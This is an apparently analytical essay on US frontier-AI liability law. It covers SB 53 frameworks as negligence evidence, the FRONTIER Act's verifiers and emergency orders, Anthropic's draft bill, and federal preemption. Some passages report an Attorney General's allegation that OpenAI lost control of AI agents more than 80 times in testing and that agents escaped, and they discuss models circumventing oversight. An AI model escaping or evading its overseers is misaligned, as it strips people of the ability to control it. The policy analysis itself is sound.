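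A law that sets no level of care can still affect what courts require under negligence law, for example by making it easier to show what precautions are customary. Before frontier developers published their plans, an injured person could not easily find this out. Now a lawyer can compare five companies' frameworks. If four promise to test their models with the refusals removed and the fifth does not, the omission is useful evidence against that company.

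A framework is limited as evidence because it contains promises, and the plaintiff would need internal records to show that the other four companies kept theirs. Companies might also copy one another's weakest terms, but a court could still find the whole industry's practice inadequate, as Judge Learned Hand did with the tugs that had no radios.

Published plans also make it harder for a developer to deny that a danger was foreseeable. A company whose SB 53 framework has a page on models "circumventing oversight mechanisms" cannot easily tell a jury that nobody had thought of that risk. Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's earlier statements in this way, alleging that the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable".

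Courts usually let a jury hear that a company violated its own safety rules, but they do not treat those rules as the legal standard. Otherwise a careful company with strict rules would be easier to sue than a careless one with none. SB 53 may strengthen the plaintiff's position because it makes following the developer's published safety framework a duty under state law. California courts presume that a defendant who violated a statute was negligent if the violation caused the injury and the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury to that kind of person.

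Suppose Company B's model later helps someone release a pathogen, and the skipped third round would have revealed the danger. The victims could argue that the company broke SB 53 and must now prove that it was careful. The company would answer that the legislature left enforcement to the Attorney General and never set a standard of care, so a private document should not become one. The victims' argument is plausible, but no court seems to have decided the point. Even if they lost that argument, they could show the jury the framework as ordinary evidence.

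The Attorney General can also sue over a broken promise without proving that anyone was hurt, by arguing that the promise misled the public. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured people it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while it failed to follow its own policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested the company's answer, and some of the incidents may have been minor.

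This gives lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague. "We test thoroughly before release" is harder to use against a company than "we run three rounds of expert testing". SB 53 punishes false statements but does little to discourage vague ones. New York's oversight office may get more detail, because it can require additional reports. Legislators could also require frameworks to name the tests and the results that would stop a release, as the June 2024 draft of SB 1047 did.

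### Whether disclosure should come first

The experts whom Newsom convened after the veto made the main case for disclosure in June 2025. They argued that policy should also draw on simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries, so that the state does not have to wait for disasters. Companies hold much of that evidence, and the experts pointed to tobacco firms, which for decades concealed what they knew about the dangers of smoking. A law that makes AI developers publish their methods and results would give legislators evidence to use instead of guesses. The experts also warned that early choices shape later policy, which is a reason not to write a poor standard into law at the start.

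The technology also changes quickly. A company can revise its framework as soon as it learns of a better test, while a legislature may need a year to amend a statute. And in 2024 developers had few agreed practices that a court could use to decide what a careful developer would do. Anthropic made this argument when it opposed enforcing SB 1047's standards before any harm had occurred, and it supported SB 53. Part of the industry, including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed even this disclosure bill.

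Critics answer that telling people about a danger does not reduce it. Mission Local quotes Calvin as saying that SB 1047 would have let the state start mandatory audits and required companies to prevent incidents in which they lose control of a model. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state policy by about two years. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, called the veto a mistake because governments should plan for an attack before it comes. None of them can show that SB 1047 would have prevented the July breach, but it would have required cybersecurity precautions before training, and those were relevant to what went wrong.

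Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna still wants the federal government to regulate AI instead. Newsom's office responded to critics by saying that he had signed SB 53 and that the law was designed to be updated as threats change. Wiener thinks SB 1047 would have covered the breach, but he told KQED that SB 53 is still strong.

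The Hugging Face breach exposes a weakness in SB 53 as a disclosure law more than it supports a duty of care. Such a law is supposed to ensure that companies tell the state about events like this, but California learned of the breach because two companies chose to publish what they knew. Legislators can fix that by widening the definition of an incident, without deciding how careful developers must be. That decision would be easier now than in 2024, because the frameworks show which precautions the leading companies already consider practical.

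## Who decides whether a developer took enough care

A legislature that requires reasonable care also has to choose who decides whether a particular company has taken it. Under the American proposals of 2025 and 2026, the decision could fall to a court after someone is hurt, a government official who can step in earlier, or a private body licensed by the government. By the time a court rules, it canLearn how the accident happened but cannot undo it. Officials and private bodies might prevent an accident, but they have to judge a danger that may never materialise.

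### Lawsuits after the harm

People can already sue a careless developer under state law. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would add a federal claim. The US attorney general, state attorneys general and injured people could all sue, and injured people could do so individually or as a group. State courts have not settled whether AI systems are products, but the bill classes them as products. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable care in designing a system or warning of its dangers. It could also be liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect, however careful it had been.

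The bill counts financial loss as harm, so it would help the customer in Ramakrishnan's example who is defrauded by a developer's AI sales agent. Group claims and suits by attorneys general matter most when a model does a little damage to many people. If a cyberattack cost two million people $150 each, the total loss would be $300 million, but no individual would hire an expert witness to recover $150.

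A House Democrat has also circulated a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### Whether compliance should be a defence

A company that has obeyed every safety rule can still lose a negligence case, because a jury may decide that a careful company would have done more. A safe harbour protects companies from this if they meet certain conditions.

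The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would stop clients from suing a developer over mistakes its system made when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer used it while serving them. The developer would be protected only if it had published the instructions that shape the model's behaviour and a description of the model's abilities and limits. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless or had deliberately done wrong.

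The RISE Act rewards disclosure, which is different from care. A developer that published its model's high error rate on drug doses could escape the patient's claim, and the doctor would be responsible for relying on the model. That is defensible if the doctor can check the dose. The same rule would make no sense for a cyberattack, because no professional checks the model's output before it harms the victim.

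California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have gone further by having the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the developer could have used the certificate as a defence. In practice, the certifier, rather than a jury, would have decided whether the developer had taken enough care.

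Such a defence gives developers a strong reason to let outsiders examine their models, and lets them know in advance what they must do to comply. But a certifier can miss a danger, and a complete defence would leave the victims to bear the resulting losses. A developer would also gain little legally from doing more than the certifier required. A legislature could instead presume that a certified developer took reasonable care, and let victims rebut this by showing, for example, that the developer had ignored a warning from its own staff. Developers would still benefit from certification, and a court could still correct a serious mistake.

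Congress can also create a defence without meaning to, as two Supreme Court cases on medical products show. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst during a heart procedure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the device, and the statute barred states from imposing different "requirements". The Court held that this word covered negligence claims, so the patient could not sue on them. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost her arm after an injection of a drug whose label the FDA had approved. The drug statute had no such clause, and she won her case.

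### The duty of care that senators discussed

The duty of care that senators negotiated in September 2026 would have let officials demand proof that a developer had taken reasonable steps, or send in auditors, before anyone was hurt. Most of what is known about the plan comes from aides and lobbyists who spoke to Reuters.

In a negligence case, the injured person has to prove that the developer was careless. The Senate plan would apparently have required the developer to prove that it was careful. Shifting the burden this way is easier to justify when the developer holds nearly all the evidence. The reports mention no new right for injured people to sue.

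Negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have to block a model. The developer could have challenged a decision to block its model in federal court. If judges could overturn only an irrational decision, the secretary's view of reasonable care would nearly always prevail. If judges considered the matter afresh, they would have to decide, perhaps within weeks, whether the company's tests for biological weapons risks were good enough.

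In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to government agencies. But it accepted that Congress may give an agency some latitude by using words like "reasonable". A secretary could therefore have relied on that word to claim considerable freedom to decide what care required, particularly if the statute expressly granted that freedom.

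Court review protects companies from officials who favour or punish particular developers. This protection matters to the industry because the US government has already halted models without a law written for that purpose. In June 2026, the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. It used export control rules to do so, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

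The Senate talks lost momentum quickly. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had publicly raised concerns by then. Everett and Gold reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

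In October, The News wrote that the three main negotiators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, had drafted a bill. But in an Associated Press story that WFTV published in November, Cruz said only that he hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The House's FRONTIER Act would give much of the work of judging developers to independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Each developer in the Act's top tier would have to hire one. Illinois's auditors will probably check mainly whether a developer followed its own safety framework, but an IVO would also judge whether the framework was good enough. It could therefore object to a developer that followed its framework fully but used a crude quiz to test whether its model could help someone make biological weapons.

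The U.S. House of Representatives text would require an organisation seeking a licence to show that it is independent of the AI industry and to submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with new technology. The under secretary of commerce for AI security could license the organisation only after finding every part of the plan adequate.

The IVO would have access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, it would report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the findings first. The procedure would then run as follows:

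1. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done, or will do, about the recommendations.
2. Within another seven days, the IVO gives its opinion on whether that is adequate.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If new information undermined an earlier favourable report, the IVO would have a week to report the change. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

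The Act does not clearly require developers to do what an IVO recommends. A developer could be fined for refusing access or missing a deadline, but failing to reach an acceptable level of safety is not on the list of violations. The under secretary would write rules on when developers had to take corrective action. If those rules were not strict, a developer could disagree with its IVO, publish the disagreement and keep its model on the market, unless the danger justified an emergency order.

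IVOs may find it hard to stay independent of developers. A developer chooses its IVO and presumably pays it, and the top tier includes only a handful of companies. An IVO with three clients could lose a third of its income by upsetting one. The Act would require rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly government report on the market. It would also require the under secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified proved inadequate, unless the IVO had reported the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. The threat of losing its licence gives an IVO a good reason to report problems, but it works only if someone discovers the IVO's mistakes. Congress could reduce the pressure from clients by having the government assign IVOs and pay them from a fee on developers.

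The Act would protect licensed IVOs from almost all claims over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the claimant would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary civil case. Someone whose business was destroyed could recover nothing from the IVO. Without this protection, small testing organisations might refuse the work, since one claim could bankrupt them. But the protection also means that an IVO would face no legal consequence for ordinary carelessness, except possibly losing its licence.

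The Act gives developers no such immunity. A favourable IVO report would probably help a developer in a negligence case, and a critical report that the developer had ignored would be strong evidence against it.

The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and assessments would become compulsory a year after the first IVO with available capacity received its licence. If the rules took the full 180 days, that might not happen until about a year and a half after the Act passed.

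### A very useful model with a small chance of disaster

IVOs would judge whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives text defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both.

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping someone kill a million people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at about $13 million, which makes the expected loss $13 billion. A $500 million safeguard that halved the chance of disaster would prevent $6.5 billion of expected loss. The table shows how the answer changes with the model's benefits.

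| Expected benefits | FRONTIER Act test without the safeguard | FRONTIER Act test with the safeguard | What reasonable care requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | Pass | Pass | Install the safeguard |
| $10 billion | Fail | Pass | Install the safeguard |
| $5 billion | Fail | Fail | Do not release the model |

The two tests give different results only for the most useful model. Under negligence law, a court can consider each precaution separately, and Judge Learned Hand's comparison would require this precaution because the expected harm it prevents is 13 times its cost. The FRONTIER Act compares the model's total benefits with its total risk, so a model worth $60 billion passes easily even if its developer leaves out a cheap safeguard that would save an expected 500 lives.

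An IVO might still recommend the safeguard, but the Act describes an IVO's recommendations as those "necessary to achieve" an acceptable level, which this model has already reached. The Act therefore requires the least from developers of the most valuable models, which may also be the most capable and dangerous. Congress could fix this by also requiring every precaution whose cost is reasonable relative to the risk it removes.

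The definition also does not specify whether to count a model's total benefits and risks or only the increase over the developer's previous model. Suppose the previous model already provided $55 billion of the $60 billion in benefits and posed almost no catastrophic risk. The new model then adds only $5 billion in benefits, which is less than the risk it adds, so it should fail. It is also unclear whether the developer's profits count as benefits. And because the definition weighs benefits only against catastrophic risk, a danger of many smaller accidents, each killing 40 people, would not count against the model.

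The estimates would also be unreliable. If the chance of disaster were one in 200, the expected loss would be $65 billion and the most useful model would fail without the safeguard, but no one can currently distinguish one in 200 from one in 1,000 with much confidence. The developer would know more than the IVO about both the risks and the benefits, and would have a reason to be optimistic about each. An IVO could respond by requiring the benefits to exceed the risks by a large margin, on the ground that mitigation has to "ensure" that the benefits are greater.

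The Food and Drug Administration uses a similar benefit-risk test to approve medicines, since few useful drugs are harmless. But the agency has results from trials on patients, and the patients who take the risk are usually the ones who benefit. A frontier model's users enjoy most of its benefits, while a pandemic would kill people who had never used it. Some people would reject a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths however useful the model was, and the Act gives IVOs no clear way to take that view into account.

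### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary a separate emergency power to suspend or restrict a developer's training, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power has a different test, which does not include the model's benefits, so the secretary could still stop a very useful model that an IVO had approved.

The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a large disaster. Under a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster does not have to be close. The secretary could therefore argue that almost any model that failed the benefit-risk test posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A court might read "imminent" more narrowly because the section concerns emergencies, but Congress would do better to specify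 how near the harm must be.

The secretary would start with a provisional order, usually after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. If there was no time for that, the order could take effect at once. The order would last up to 45 days. A developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order, but could appoint the person running the hearing.

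No court could review a provisional order while it was in force, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. For a developer training on 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, 45 idle days would cost $216 million. To continue the suspension, the secretary would have to issue a final order with written reasons. The final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would normally stay in force during the case.

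An order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless the order exempted them, new models trained largely on its outputs. This would stop a developer from avoiding the order by distilling the banned model into a smaller one. Anyone bound by the order could face a penalty of $10 million for each day they violated it, and up to ten years in prison if the violation was wilful.

The Act would also bar any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This might conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act, which Broadband Breakfast describes as letting the Department of Homeland Security order a system to slow down or stop after a reportable incident. If Congress passed both bills, it would need a cross-reference in the second to be sure that both powers survived.

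### Anthropic's draft and Cantwell's framework

In October 2026, Anthropic confirmed that it had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill, which Politico had obtained. According to Reuters, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

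Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The Commerce Department would be the only agency that could then ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to suspend the model.

| Proposal | Who judges | Test | When |
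|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Judge and jury | Reasonable care, or an unreasonably dangerous defect | After harm |
| SB 813 as introduced | Private certifier | The certifier's own standards, under a plan approved by the state | Before harm, with effect in later lawsuits |
| Senate duty of care | Commerce secretary, then a federal court | Reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic risks | Before release |
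| FRONTIER Act, IVOs | Licensed verifier | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | At least every six months |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Commerce secretary, then a federal court | Present or impending catastrophic risk | At any time |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable and imminent risk of a large disaster | Before or after release |

Anthropic's draft differs from the FRONTIER Act mainly in who has to go to court. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government stops the model and the developer may sue later, while under Anthropic's draft the model keeps running until the government persuades a judge to stop it. Requiring a judge's approval protects developers from hasty or biased officials, which Anthropic has reason to want after its suspension in June. It is riskier if a model is already attacking outside systems, though judges can issue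 temporary orders within hours if necessary.

Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* criticised the high threshold for harm and the conflict of interest when developers pay their evaluators. Both criticisms are fair, but they apply almost as well to the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same numbers and has developers hire their own IVOs. The headline leaves out that serious injuries count towards the threshold and that the government could act on a risk before anyone had died.

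Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He seems right, based on the reported terms. The draft lists fewer kinds of disaster, has evaluators register instead of meeting the FRONTIER Act's detailed licensing conditions, and does not let the government alone stop a model.

Cantwell presented her own framework for catastrophic AI risks the same day the House Democrat circulated the liability draft, according to Law360. As the top Democrat on her committee, she would normally become its chair if the party won the Senate, so her framework may influence a 2027 bill more than the September talks do.

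### Which state laws would survive

The federal proposals would also affect which state laws remain in force. The first attempts at preemption did not replace state laws with a federal safety standard. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court.

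The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the president alone cannot cancel state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the group makes the same objection to a statement proposed by the Federal Trade Commission. Congress can displace state law, so the dispute is now over the wording of its bills.

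The June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use such a clause in court to strike down state protections. One of them, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, said in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). His objection would be stronger against the FRONTIER Act as introduced, because its preemption clause has no end date.

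According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the FRONTIER Act would bar "new substantive obligations" in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law this would displace. A state could argue that a law it passed in 2025 is not "new". The sponsors' stated aim makes that argument harder, but the summary is not part of the bill.

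A state duty of care might survive the Act, because the three subjects do not include a duty to take reasonable precautions or a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. Read literally, the Act would displace California's disclosure law but let California pass something like the core of SB 1047. That would be an odd result for a bill meant to create one national standard, since a duty of care can burden a developer more than a reporting requirement. Developers would argue that a state duty of care interfered with the federal system, and a court might agree.

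Ordinary negligence claims should survive too, because the Act preserves state laws that apply generally and do not target AI developers. A developer might still cite the catheter case to argue that a verdict for failing to warn the public imposes a "requirement" about risk disclosure. The exception for general laws is a good answer, but one sentence expressly preserving claims for injury would prevent years of litigation. The Senate plan posed a similar danger because it would have stopped states from enforcing their laws on certain risks, including help with nuclear or biological weapons. If those laws had included negligence law, victims could have lost their existing claims.

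Representative Lori Trahan's November outline would turn the FRONTIER Act's preemption into a "federal floor" that overrides only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that her new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

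A federal floor would need a rule for comparing state laws with federal law. Suppose a state requires developers to report incidents within 24 hours, but only if someone is hurt, while federal law allows 72 hours but covers any loss of control. Comparing the laws clause by clause would keep the 24-hour deadline for injuries and apply the federal rule to everything else. That would protect people best but give developers two sets of duties to follow. Comparing each law as a whole would be simpler, but a judge would have to decide whether the shorter deadline or the broader coverage mattered more.

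Industry groups want a single set of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but roughly $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption it assumes. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, most of which have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so it is weak evidence of what three similar laws on frontier models cost. The association's president, Matt Schruers, makes a better argument, that companies face differing definitions and requirements across 50 states. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group, answered at the same December event that Congress could provide consistency by matching the strongest state protections.

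### After the midterm elections

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, with a few seats undecided. Trahan's version could therefore pass the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans to join them.

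President Trump could still veto the bill, and he has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. If every member voted and all Democrats supported the override, it would also need the votes of 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Cruz's wish for a bipartisan agreement therefore has some practical importance, and Democrats have a reason to offer Republicans some preemption in return for a duty of care or government power to stop a model.

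Democrats have not agreed on what to pass first. Senator John Hickenlooper wants strong requirements for outside evaluation and clear rules for holding companies accountable, according to WFTV. Representative Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership, is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure, which would also set a federal floor. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for liability rules and for government authority to halt dangerous models.

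The states may act sooner. Democrats also won six more governorships, for a total of 30. Fiefia's bill on safety plans and incident reports failed in the Utah Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". He has since won a seat in that chamber and plans to reintroduce it in 2027.
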